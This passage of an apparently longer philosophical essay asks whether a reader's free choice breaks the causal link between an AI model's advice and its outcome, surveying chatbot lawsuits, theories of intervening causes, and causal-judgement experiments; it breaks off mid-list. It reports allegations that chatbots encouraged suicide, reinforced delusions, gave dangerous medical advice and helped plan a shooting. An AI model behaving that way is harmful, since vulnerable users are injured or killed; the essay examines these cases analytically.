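The first lawsuit against a chatbot company to attract wide attention was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one of them, and in February 2024 he died by suicide shortly after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the families in several such suits, summarises her complaint as arguing that his death was the "predictable result" of the defendants' conduct.

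According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants mostly argued at the first stage that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, ruled out every claim, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Their main arguments were not about Setzer's choice. The judge allowed most of the case to continue. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so she did not find that the chatbot had caused anything, but she accepted that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she wrote that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public.

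No jury considered whether that risk had caused the death. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 because the two sides had agreed to settle, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company has directly disputed what caused a death. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. They allege that OpenAI gave the model features meant to make users dependent on it and, shortly before the model's launch, replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to stay in them. They argue that OpenAI should have foreseen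 what a vulnerable teenager might do after such conversations, which does not require them to deny that their son made a choice.

OpenAI's reply combines several arguments about causation:

- **Earlier causes.** The company says that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This amounts to denying that the conversations made the difference.
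- **The user's own conduct.** It also says that his misuse of the product "directly and proximately" caused or contributed to the harm, "in whole or in part", as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the filing. The company's terms of use forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm.
- **Doubt about any cause.** Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* notes that the filing is sceptical about the extent to which anyone can attribute a "cause" to the death at all.

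The argument about misuse is the closest of these to novus actus interveniens, but it is much more flexible. The words "in part" leave room for a court to divide responsibility between Raine and the company, as the judges in *Corr* were willing to consider. OpenAI also calls the use "unforeseeable", which suggests that its lawyers don't expect to win just by showing that he acted voluntarily. They would struggle to use the doctrine in its pure form, because Lord Bingham's rule concerns adults of sound mind, and Williams's version requires the later actor to have "reached responsible years".

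The user's age will not settle the other suits, because the users who died include people aged 23, 26 and 48. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Four of the suits also allege a breach of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

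*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 1 December 2026) describes the latest suit in the group, which had grown to 33. In it, a father alleges that ChatGPT introduced his 15-year-old son to dark philosophical ideas without being asked. If he can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the boy raised those ideas himself. But the main legal dispute so far is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, since strict product liability applies only to products. No judge appears to have ruled yet on whether a user's own act breaks the chain of causation between the chatbot and a death.

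Some suits concern harm to other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a separate federal case is about whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but the ruling did not address causation. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has answered that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Hart and Honoré thought an adult's deliberate crime was the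 kind of act most likely to break a causal chain, so the widow may have a harder task than the parents of a child who died.

Two smaller cases look much more like the library petition, because the users seem to have done what ChatGPT advised for the reasons it gave. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor says that its medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If the advice was as inaccurate as they allege, the users' decisions were uninformed and would not break the causal chain even under Hart and Honoré's principle. A case in which a competent adult was harmed by following accurate advice would test step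 3 more directly, but that person would have little reason to sue.

The number of cases is still rising. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the claims for negligence and wrongful death will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. Settlements like the one in *Garcia* could delay any general answer for years.

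### Whose intentions the courts examine

All these suits are against companies, and sometimes the people who run them. The plaintiffs have to show that a company was careless or sold something defective, and that this led to the harm. They don't have to show that the model had a goal, just as a manufacturer can be liable for a badly designed ladder even though a ladder has no goals.

The California law on encouraging suicide comes closest to raising the question, since it requires someone to have acted deliberately. But it applies to persons, so a court would presumably look for deliberate action by OpenAI's staff. If it found none, it could reject the claim, whatever the model's own dispositions.

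In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that courts can and should trace responsibility through people's decisions about what a system will optimise, what data to train it on and where to deploy it. A judge can do this without taking a view on AI consciousness. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides, where the company chooses the odds but not the result of any particular throw. He even claims that the chain of human intention can weaken but never breaks.

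That claim covers the path from the company to the text. Hilbert says much less about the reader's later decision. He does say that responsibility may shift towards users whose instructions dominated a harmful output, especially if they got around reasonable safeguards. But this concerns the user's part in producing the text, while the petition case is about what someone does after reading it.

The court decisions count against the simplest form of step 3. English and American judges have often held people responsible for what somebody else later decided to do, and in *Carter* the defendant had used only words. But in most of these cases the judges either found something wrong with the later decision, such as pressure, illness or missing information, or relied on what the first person intended. *Kennedy* remains good law for an informed adult under no pressure, which the woman with the petition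 appears to be. None of the decisions bears directly on step 5. A verdict for or against OpenAI would not be evidence of whether ChatGPT wanted a user to come to harm.

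## Whether one agent's words can cause another's free action

Courts discuss causation to decide who should be held responsible for a death or an injury, so their rulings don't settle whether a reader's free choice really ends a causal connection. Step 3 of the argument from intervening choice could still be true as a claim about causation itself. In that case, the model's advice did not cause the woman to sign the library petition, regardless of what a judge might consider fair.

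Someone who accepts step 3 has to explain why a person's free choice differs from other intermediate causes. When one domino knocks over another, which knocks over a third, nobody thinks the middle domino stops the first from being a cause of the third one's fall.

### Free acts without causes

One explanation is that nothing causes a free act. *Libertarians* about free will think that people sometimes act freely and could not do so if earlier events determined everything they did. Some go further. Carl Ginet (2014) argues in *Can an Indeterministic Cause Leave a Choice Up to the Agent?* that a person's free actions cannot have causes at all, and Goetz, in *Libertarian Choice*, describes choices as uncaused mental actions. If they are right, the model's text might cause the woman's understanding of it, but not her decision to sign.

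According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, philosophers used to assume that a cause always makes its effect inevitable, so an act that could have gone otherwise had to be uncaused. This reason for thinking that free acts are uncaused lost its force in the twentieth century, when the idea that a cause may make its effect only probable became popular.

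Ginet relies on an argument about luck instead. Suppose the model's advice and the woman's fondness for libraries together cause her to sign, but without making it certain that she will. Ginet concludes that even with this weaker sort of cause, whether she signs would be a matter of chance rather than up to her. But it is not obvious that an uncaused event would be any less a matter of luck.

Critics doubt that anyone could control uncaused acts, since controlling something usually involves causing it. Ginet answers that a basic action, one that an agent performs directly, has an "actish" feel, meaning that it seems to the agent as if she is making it happen. But he accepts that somebody could produce the same feel by stimulating her brain, and she would hardly be acting then.

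Another puzzle is what makes it true that someone acted for one reason rather than another. In an example adapted from Ginet, a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is asleep. She wants the glasses, and she would also like to wake him for his company, though she knows he needs the rest. Many philosophers would say she went in for the glasses if her desire for them caused her to go in. Ginet says she did if, as she went in, she intended to satisfy that desire. His critics reply that she could have had this intention even if it was her wish for company that moved her.

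If Ginet's answer works, he can say that the woman in the petition case signed *because of* the model's reasons while denying that anything caused her to sign. She only has to intend her signature to serve the purpose those reasons described.

The philosopher Justin Capes questions whether libertarians need free acts to be uncaused. They typically want a free agent to be able to do otherwise, to be the ultimate source of what she does, or both. Capes argues that an act can meet these requirements even if earlier events cause it, as long as those events do not make it inevitable. Many libertarians base their theories on such causes, and those theories do not support step 3.

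On a related view, a free act does have a cause, but the cause is a person, not an event. The philosopher Jimmy Doyle applied this view to novus actus interveniens after the London bombings of July 2005, when people were arguing about whether Tony Blair was partly to blame. *Jimmy Doyle on human agency* (Bertram, 2005) quotes him as saying that a human action "cuts short the chain of causally-connected events" that follow from any earlier action. Doyle still thought that someone who tempts, incites or predictably enrages another person may share responsibility for what that person does without having caused it.

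Bertram remarked that if Doyle is right, much of history and social science rests on a mistake, including books on the causes of the world wars. Doyle replied that historians could still say that earlier events *raised the probability* of a particular act, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Another commenter asked why an agent who can be a cause cannot also be an effect. Parents help shape who their children become, and so seem to help cause what the children later choose. Doyle's theory needs an answer, because if agents can be effects, a causal chain can run through them.

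### A dollar for wiggling your ears

Fred Dretske reached a similar conclusion while still holding that free acts have causes. He was a *compatibilist*, someone who thinks people can act freely even if earlier events determine what they do. In *The Metaphysics Of Freedom* (1992), Dretske imagines offering Jimmy a dollar to wiggle his ears. Jimmy wants the dollar, so he wiggles them. When a person presses a button and a bell rings, we say that the person rang the bell. Yet nobody would say that Dretske wiggled Jimmy's ears, even though his offer caused a belief that helped to make them move.

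Dretske's explanation depends on what an action is. According to McCann's summary in *Dretske on the Metaphysics of Freedom*, Jimmy's action is the whole process in which something inside him causes his ears to move, and the movement is only the last part. Somebody else might therefore cause the ears to move without causing Jimmy's action. When the person in the middle acts intentionally, Dretske wrote, the "causal buck" stops with that person, and so does the responsibility.

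McCann replies that this account of action gives no reason why an action could be a cause but not an effect. Pressing a button is also a process with an inner cause and an outer movement, and it still causes the bell to ring. His reply is more persuasive because he defends a noncausal theory of free action, so he would presumably have welcomed another argument that offers do not cause people to act.

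Even if Dretske is right, his view gives little support to the argument from intervening choice. He accepts in a note that we may be responsible, even causally, for the *result* of what another person does. So the model might not have caused the woman's act of signing, but it could still have caused the petition to have one more name on it. Anyone looking for evidence of what the model wanted could use the extra name instead of the act.

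Ginet's and Dretske's theories also differ from Hart and Honoré's on when the causal chain breaks. Hart and Honoré held that it stays intact when someone acts because of a threat or a lie. Dretske thinks that a person acting under a threat is metaphysically as free as anyone else acting for a reason, and that we call the act involuntary on moral grounds. Lies raise the same difficulty for Ginet. If the model had invented the plan to close the library on Saturdays, the woman would still have made up her own mind, and it is hard to see why that decision would have a cause when her better-informed one had none. An argument from uncaused choices would therefore seem to imply that the liar, like the honest adviser, did not cause what the other person did.

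### A rule about responsibility

Glanville Williams agreed with Hart and Honoré that a later person's free choice relieves the earlier person of responsibility, but he did not think this followed from the nature of causation. Under what he called the autonomy doctrine, only the last person to exercise free choice in the matter, together with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. As du Bois-Pedain reports in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Williams added that the doctrine is not "a scientific theory about the universe". It applies only to deciding who is responsible. Scientists study the causes of human behaviour, he wrote, and a judge may properly consider those causes when passing sentence.

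This matters for step 3 because in *Kennedy*, the leading English authority for that step, the House of Lords relied on Williams as well as on Hart and Honoré. Lord Bingham took from Williams the idea that a person's voluntary act starts a new chain of causation. But Williams had written that lawyers regard the act in this way "within the doctrine of responsibility", and that what breaks is a "moral connection". He was careful not to make a claim about causation itself.

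A rule of this kind can be sensible. The law treats people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although they have hardly changed since the day before. Similarly, there may be good reasons to treat an informed adult as the sole author of her decisions, for instance that she would be insulted if we didn't. Those reasons would hold even if the model's advice had clearly caused her to sign.

### Feinberg on triggering other people

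The American philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the autonomy doctrine's picture of human action in "Causing Voluntary Actions", a 1966 paper about Hart and Honoré's book. Du Bois-Pedain suggests that their formula rests on the thought that either A's will or B's will controls what B does, so the act cannot belong to both. Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. He wrote that people often trigger each other's actions, sometimes on purpose.

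Feinberg compared people to guns with lighter or heavier triggers. If a slight and ordinary stimulus from A is enough to make B act, most of the explanation lies in B's complicated character, and we tend to regard the act as B's alone. If B acts only under a very strong stimulus, A's contribution explains more, and the act belongs partly to A. Du Bois-Pedain uses this idea to explain why the attacker in *Wallace* could still be responsible for a death that her victim had chosen. For Feinberg, an act can be B's own to a greater or lesser degree, whereas step 3 treats every free and informed choice as completely breaking the causal chain.

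Feinberg also proposed a principle to replace Hart and Honoré's. The more *expectable* a piece of behaviour is, "whether voluntary or not", the less likely it is to break the causal connection. He did not define "expectable", but du Bois-Pedain gathers from his examples that it covers two kinds of reaction. Some are the sort of thing that people do. Others may be very unusual, but the first person expected them because of special knowledge about the second person.

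The principle gives plausible results for the petition. Many people who care about a library would sign after reading good reasons to, so the woman's signature does not break the connection. If she had instead used the petition to find addresses for threatening letters, hardly anyone would have expected it, and the connection would probably have been broken.

However, Feinberg's two ideas can conflict. Imagine a man who signs every petition about libraries he sees. He needs almost no prompting, so by the comparison with triggers his signature is nearly all his own doing. But his signature is also about as expectable as a signature can be, so by the principle its connection to whoever showed him the petition should be strongest. Du Bois-Pedain deals with a similar problem by saying that an easy trigger is no excuse for someone who knowingly exploits it, as Field did with the man he encouraged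 to drink.

That seems right about blame but strange as a claim about causation. A lit match sets fire to petrol whether or not the person holding it knows what petrol does. A connection between two people's acts is not purely causal if it depends on what one of them knew about the other. Feinberg's claim that people trigger each other's free acts is about causation, and it counts against step 3. His principle about expectable behaviour works better as a guide to who is responsible.

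### Blomberg's two killings

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, compares two imaginary murders, with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*. In one, *Testimony*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered someone loved by Omar, an armed robber who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

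In *Lone Killer*, Stringer himself aims a gun at Mouzone. He knows that if he pulls the trigger, the probability that Mouzone will die is again 0.8. He pulls it, and Mouzone dies.

*Testimony* resembles the petition case more closely than most of the court cases do, because Stringer affects Omar only by telling him something true. He makes no threats and has no authority over Omar. Blomberg thinks no legal system that he knows of would hold Stringer liable, but argues that Stringer is as morally responsible for the killing in *Testimony* as in *Lone Killer*.

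Blomberg starts with the things a person controls directly, such as decisions and movements of the body. He gives five conditions which are together enough to make someone responsible for an act of this kind:

- She has direct control over the act.
- She knows what she is doing.
- She knows whether it matters morally.
- She can feel and understand moral reactions, such as guilt and indignation.
- Her motives are her own and did not come from manipulation that bypassed her reasoning.

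A further principle holds that someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible for an outcome it causes, if she intended and foresaw that the act would cause it in roughly the way it did. If the act was wrong and came from ill will, she is also to blame for the outcome.

Stringer directly controls only his finger in *Lone Killer*, and only his lips, tongue and vocal cords in *Testimony*. Even after he pulls the trigger, a passing bird could stop the bullet. In both cases he intends Mouzone's death, thinks it has a 0.8 chance of happening, and brings it about roughly as he planned. Blomberg concludes that if Stringer is fully to blame for the killing when he uses a gun, he is also fully to blame when he uses Omar.

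This does not reduce Omar's guilt. Blomberg rejects what he calls the pie model, in which people divide a fixed amount of blame for a wrong. He also leaves open whether Stringer *killed* Mouzone in *Testimony*, since the verb "kill" may not apply when someone else pulls the trigger, just as "signed" applies only to the woman with the petition.

The comparison assumes that people can be responsible for things that depend partly on luck, such as whether a shot hits. Philosophers who disagree would hold Stringer responsible only for trying to bring about a death. But he tried in both cases, so they also have no obvious reason to judge him differently in one than in the other.

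The argument has an important limit for step 3. It extends responsibility only if the act causes the outcome, so the comparison cannot prove that Stringer's words caused Omar to shoot. It shows that if they did, Omar's freedom is no further reason to excuse Stringer. A language model also cannot simply take Stringer's place in the comparison, because it is doubtful whether a model can feel or understand guilt, and the argument from intervening choice is partly about whether a model intends anything. Blomberg's defence of the assumption that words can cause free acts does apply to the petition.

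### Objections about causation, control and policy

Blomberg finds it implausible that free acts have no causes, because ordinary dealings between people would then make no sense. When a visitor asks a passerby the way to the station and the passerby tells her, the question seems to cause the answer, even though the passerby could have walked on.

Blomberg then uses an example to show how an act can be up to one person and still have a cause in what another did. Stringer puts poison in Mouzone's food, and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poisoning becomes a cause of Mouzone's death. If Omar keeps the antidote in his pocket, the poisoning causes the death, even though Omar could have prevented it. In the same way, Blomberg argues, it is up to Omar whether Stringer's words become a cause of the shooting.

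A noncausal libertarian will point out that poison works by itself unless somebody stops it, while Stringer's words do nothing to Mouzone unless Omar acts on them. So the example does not prove that the words caused the shooting. But it does show that "it was up to Omar" and "Stringer's act was a cause" can both be true of the same death, which answers anyone who thinks the first rules out the second.

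Another objection is that Stringer has too little control over what Omar does. Philosophers call a causal connection *sensitive* if small changes in the circumstances would have prevented the effect. Omar has many other desires, and if he had spotted a police car outside Mouzone's house, he might have gone home. Dretske and others think that an agent's control over an outcome requires a less sensitive connection. On a related theory, the source of an outcome is the event that causes it most robustly, and for a free act this will usually be the intention of the person who performs it.

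Dretske points out that sensitivity differs from improbability. Someone who plants a bomb with a randomising device attached is a killer if it goes off, however low the odds were. So although Stringer's two plans have the same chance of success, he may not have the same sort of control over each.

Blomberg replies partly by denying that a causal connection is always fragile when it runs through other people. Omar's taste for revenge may be so strong and steady that almost nothing would deter him. According to McCann, David Lewis, who introduced the idea of sensitivity in his work on causation, did not think that a causal chain becomes sensitive simply by going through other people's actions.

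Blomberg also denies that a plan's fragility excuses the planner. A murderer whose contraption needed every ball and lever to work perfectly would still be responsible if it worked as he had planned. Blomberg's most extreme example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana, a supremely intelligent being in a deterministic universe, assembles a human embryo knowing that it will grow into a man who, thirty years later, will think carefully and decide to do what she wants. The slightest change along the way might have ruined her plan, but she still seems responsible for what the man does.

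Blomberg thinks responsibility for an outcome depends on whether the first person can intend and foresee the path to it. Short, simple chains matter only because they tend to be robust, which makes them easier to foresee. Diana's case supports this in principle, though no adviser knows as much as she does. Someone who recommends a petition to a stranger knows much less about what the stranger will do than Stringer knows about Omar. The case for holding the adviser responsible for a signature is weaker because the adviser can foresee less, and the stranger's freedom has no bearing on it.

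Finally, Blomberg replies to people who defend the autonomy doctrine as a legal policy. He describes a variant, *Deception*, in which Mouzone is innocent and Stringer frames him with fabricated evidence. Most people would hold Stringer responsible for that killing, and American courts could convict him of instigating it. But Stringer may be able to predict Omar's reaction to the truth just as well as his reaction to the lie. Blomberg accepts that the law might still do well to treat the cases differently, because courts judge after the event and have trouble finding out what a defendant foresaw, and a lie is good evidence of ill will and control. This would justify the doctrine as a rule of thumb for courts, but it wouldn't show that Stringer's true words had any less effect on Omar.

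### Moore's test for intervening causes

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, believes that the law should track real causation. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, he discusses the view that justice requires people to answer for the harms they culpably cause. Some legal theorists take this to mean the harms that common sense would say they caused. Moore finds that implausible, because common beliefs about causation do not change what caused what. According to Beebee's *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (2013), Moore thinks the distinction between intervening causes and other causes makes sense only if it matches a relation that exists independently of anyone's mind.

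Intervening causes often fail this standard. In one of Moore's examples, a man puts a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. Then either a passing stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion, or lightning does. Under the usual legal rules, the man did not cause the guard's death in either version. Lightning makes no choices and is caused by the weather, so a lack of earlier causes cannot explain why the chain breaks in both versions. A better explanation is that the man did nothing to prompt either the stranger or the lightning, whereas the model did prompt the woman to sign.

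Moore's summary of English and American law on intervening actors supports the same conclusion. For a later person's act to count as an intervening cause, that person must, among other things, act independently of any motive the defendant supplied and be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm. The woman acted on the reasons the model gave her, and she did nothing wrong. Lord Bingham's rule in *Kennedy* includes neither condition, but if Moore has described the general pattern correctly, her signature is a poor example of an intervening cause even in law.

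In *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, Moore also rejects the idea that accomplices cannot cause a crime because the main offender's act intervenes. He lists it among the "bad reasons" for thinking that an accomplice's liability is not causal.

Moore's entry also mentions that causation may fade gradually as well as end suddenly. Hart and Honoré's account leaves out gradual fading. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been a but-for cause of somebody's reading an encyclopedia today, but his contribution faded out long ago. If this is right, the model contributed more to the woman's signature than to a council vote, months later, to keep the library open. But this fading doesn't depend on human choices, since a cause's contribution would also fade along a row of dominoes.

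### What is left of step 3

Noncausal libertarians can keep step 3. Nothing in Feinberg, Blomberg or Moore refutes the view that free acts are uncaused, and someone who holds that view on other grounds can consistently say that the model did not cause the woman to sign. But anyone who says this must say the same of human advisers. A friend who spent a month persuading her would not have caused her signature either, even though he clearly wanted her to sign.

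A noncausal libertarian would also have to describe what advice does. Suppose a website shows the model's recommendation to a random half of its visitors, and twice as many people sign in that half. With enough visitors, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. She could say, as Doyle does, that the recommendation raised the probability of signing, or, following Ginet, that people signed for the reasons it gave. These are real links between the text and the signatures, and much the same ones we would use to work out what the persistent friend wanted. To get from step 3 to the conclusion, she would have to show that such links don't count because they are not strictly causal.

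Most of the philosophers discussed here allow that a free act can have causes outside the agent. If they are right, the advice in the petition case plausibly caused the woman to sign, since she would not have signed without it and signed for the reasons it gave. Hart and Honoré's principle could then still hold as a rule about who is responsible for what, which is all that Williams claimed for his own doctrine.

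Step 4 would then have to mean that an agent cannot bring about something it is not responsible for, which is false. A toddler who pushes a vase off a shelf to hear it smash has brought about the smash, and we can tell that she wanted it, though nobody would hold her responsible. Step 4 therefore needs a separate argument about what it takes to bring something about, because a rule about responsibility cannot establish that.

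## How people and formal models pick out a cause when a choice intervenes

Hart and Honoré claimed to describe how ordinary people pick out causes, and experiments can check that claim. If people stopped treating an earlier act as a cause whenever a free choice followed it, step 3 of the argument from intervening choice would at least fit the everyday meaning of "cause". Psychologists usually test such claims by giving people short stories, changing a detail between versions, and asking how much each person or event caused the outcome.

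### Voluntary acts and natural events

One experiment used Hart and Honoré's story of the fire in the bracken. Summers reports that McClure and colleagues found people gave more causal importance to a person who revived the flames than to a wind that did the same, and more to a person who started the fire than to lightning. So people favour voluntary acts as causes at the beginning of a chain as well as at the end.

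In 2010, Hilton, McClure and Sutton used stories about a car, an avalanche and a train to test whether people prefer voluntary causes simply because they make the outcome more probable. For example, a person who wants a fire is more likely to cause one than a breeze is. According to Summers, people still preferred the voluntary cause when it was no more likely than the physical one to produce the outcome.

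Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate the events in sequences that ended badly. Participants rated intentional acts as more of a cause than unintentional acts or physical events. They also tended to give higher ratings to later events than to earlier ones, and to acts whose results the agent could foresee.

The woman who signs the library petition acts voluntarily and last, so people would probably call her decision a strong cause of the signature. It is less clear how they would rate the advice. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) cites older studies in which people rated the first agent in a chain as less of a cause if the second agent acted voluntarily. This gives some support to the choice principle. But a lower rating doesn't mean that people no longer saw the first agent as a cause, and the second agent in such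 stories was usually not doing what the first had asked.

### One person instructs and another acts

In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) studied a case closer to advice. Ninety people in the UK read about a trial in which Adam had told Ben to attack a woman called Veronica and make it look like an accident. Ben attacked her, and she died. Ben said he would not have attacked her without Adam's instructions.

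Participants rated each man's causal responsibility for the death from 0 to 100. Ben's average was 89.9. Adam's was 75.0, even though Ben acted voluntarily and was the only one who touched Veronica. The averages add up to far more than 100, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the men.

In a second experiment, some of the 99 participants read a version in which Veronica survived the attack with a damaged leg and later died because the injury made her fall downstairs. These participants gave both men somewhat lower ratings, but the averages stayed above 75.

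Hart and Honoré could accept all of this, since they made exceptions for people who act in concert or are given a reason to act. The results are more of a problem for step 3, which has no such exceptions. They are not decisive, because a question about "causal responsibility" may lead people to think about blame, and an instruction to attack someone is much more forceful than advice about a petition.

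### First agents who intend the outcome

Cheung and colleagues then varied what the two men intended, in an experiment with 136 people. Adam told Ben either to kill or only to "rough up" Veronica, and Ben killed her either on purpose or by accident. When Adam intended the death, his average rating for causal responsibility was 88.9, not reliably different from Ben's 91.8. When Adam did not intend the death, his average was 80.3 and Ben's was 95.4.

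People's comparisons of the two men did not detectably depend on whether Ben killed her on purpose. This fits poorly with the choice principle, which implies that a deliberate killing should displace Adam as the cause more than an accidental one.

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, found a similar effect for people who manipulate others from a distance. In their main story, a government destroys farm machinery and food stores, and a group of hungry workers then raids a village and kills people. The government plans the raid in one version and destroys the food by accident in the other. In both versions, the workers face the same shortage and know nothing of any plan.

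In one of the experiments, 123 people said how much they agreed that the government had made the workers attack, that it had caused them to attack, and that they had attacked because of the government. Average agreement was 5.02 when the government had planned the raid and 3.98 when it had not. The difference was larger, 5.45 against 3.69, in an experiment with 189 people and four stories. These questions are directly relevant to step 3 because they concern whether one agent caused another's *act*, not merely the harm that followed.

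Whether the result matches the plan also affects blame. In a version that 334 people read, the government always planned a raid, but the workers sometimes attacked a different village than the government intended. People blamed the workers slightly more when they departed from the plan (4.27 versus 3.89), but blamed the government equally in both cases.

People seem to rate a first agent as more of a cause if that agent intended the outcome, but it is harder to say how much of the effect comes from intention alone. Adam also gave a different instruction when he wanted Veronica dead, and the government that planned the raid also foresaw it. The workers' choice was neither well informed nor made under good conditions, so Hart and Honoré would not have expected it to break the causal chain.

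The first agents in these stories were people or governments, and readers might judge an AI adviser differently. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) reports that knowledge of how people attribute blame is limited even for chains of human influence.

### When someone else's wrongdoing lowers a rating

People may also rate an earlier agent as less of a cause because a later act was *wrong*. In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Kominsky and colleagues use the term *causal superseding* for this effect, in which one agent's violation of a norm makes another agent seem less of a cause.

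In their first experiment, 60 people read about Sue, who buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and Bill, who gets the right half from a friend. If Bill bought his half, people gave Sue an average rating of 4.40 out of 7 for causing them both to own the pair. If he stole it, her rating fell to 3.37, though she had done the same thing.

In the second experiment, with 120 people, Billy and Suzy both use a computer at nine o'clock, which in one version deletes emails that contain viruses. Suzy's rating for causing this good outcome was 4.27 if Billy had permission to use the computer and 2.90 if he did not. Because the outcome was good, this difference counts against the idea that people were just looking for someone to blame.

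Kominsky and colleagues explain the effect by the alternatives people imagine. When somebody breaks a rule, people naturally imagine the rule being kept. If Bill had not stolen his bookend, Sue's purchase would not have been enough to complete the pair. Her contribution therefore seems to depend on his theft, and people are less willing to call it a cause.

If this is right, the effect should disappear when the first agent's act would have been enough by itself. In the third experiment, 240 people read about an office with a motion detector, which Billy and Suzy set off by arriving at nine. In some versions, Billy was forbidden to come in then. His breaking the rule reduced Suzy's rating from 4.11 to 2.46 when the detector needed two people, but made almost no difference when one person was enough (4.62 and 4.53).

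A fourth experiment, with 120 people, tested an unlikely event instead of wrongdoing. A player won a game by flipping heads on a coin and rolling high enough with two dice. The coin flip's average rating as a cause fell from 5.19 to 2.88 when the required roll was very unlikely. Again, the effect disappeared when either heads or a high enough roll was sufficient to win.

By this account, people rate the advice as less of a cause if the reader's choice was wrong or surprising. The woman's decision to sign the petition was neither. If she had used the petition to find people to threaten, her malice would probably have superseded the advice. The comparison is imperfect because neither agent in these experiments influenced the other, whereas the chatbot gave the woman her reasons.

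### Ranking causes by how normal the alternative is

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock turn a similar idea into a formal theory. They describe a situation with variables, such as M, which is 1 if someone lights a match and 0 if not. *Structural equations* then state how some variables depend on others. If a fire (F) needs both a match and oxygen (O), the equation is F = min(M, O), so F is 1 only when M and O are both 1. The equation works in one direction, so lighting the match changes whether there is a fire, but starting a fire some other way does not light the match.

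The equations determine what would have happened if some variable had been different. Every but-for cause counts as a cause. The full definition also allows other variables to change at the same time, within limits, to handle cases where either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. For example, if lightning and an arsonist both set fire to a forest, the fire depends on the lightning once we suppose that the arsonist stayed at home.

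A *witness* is a situation in which changing the candidate cause removes the outcome. For the match, the witness is a world with oxygen but no match and no fire. For the oxygen, it is a world with a lit match but no oxygen and no fire.

Halpern and Hitchcock then add an ordering of worlds from more to less normal, with room for pairs that nobody can compare. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. The ordering has two jobs:

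- **Admission.** A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A world without oxygen is much stranger than the actual one, so the oxygen drops out and the match remains.
- **Ranking.** If several causes remain, the one with the most normal witness ranks highest, and people should be most willing to call it the cause.

People who agree on every equation in a causal model can still disagree about causes if they differ on what is normal. Suppose a neighbour does not water some flowers in hot weather, and they die. Her failure counts as a cause if she had promised to water them, because watering them would then have been normal, but it may not if she had no reason to water them.

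### The spilled petrol

Halpern and Hitchcock apply their theory to the case of Anne's spilled petrol and Bob's cigarette. They use six variables, each of which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- **AN:** Anne is negligent.
- **AS:** Anne spills the petrol.
- **BC:** Bob is careless and does not notice the petrol.
- **BM:** Bob is malicious.
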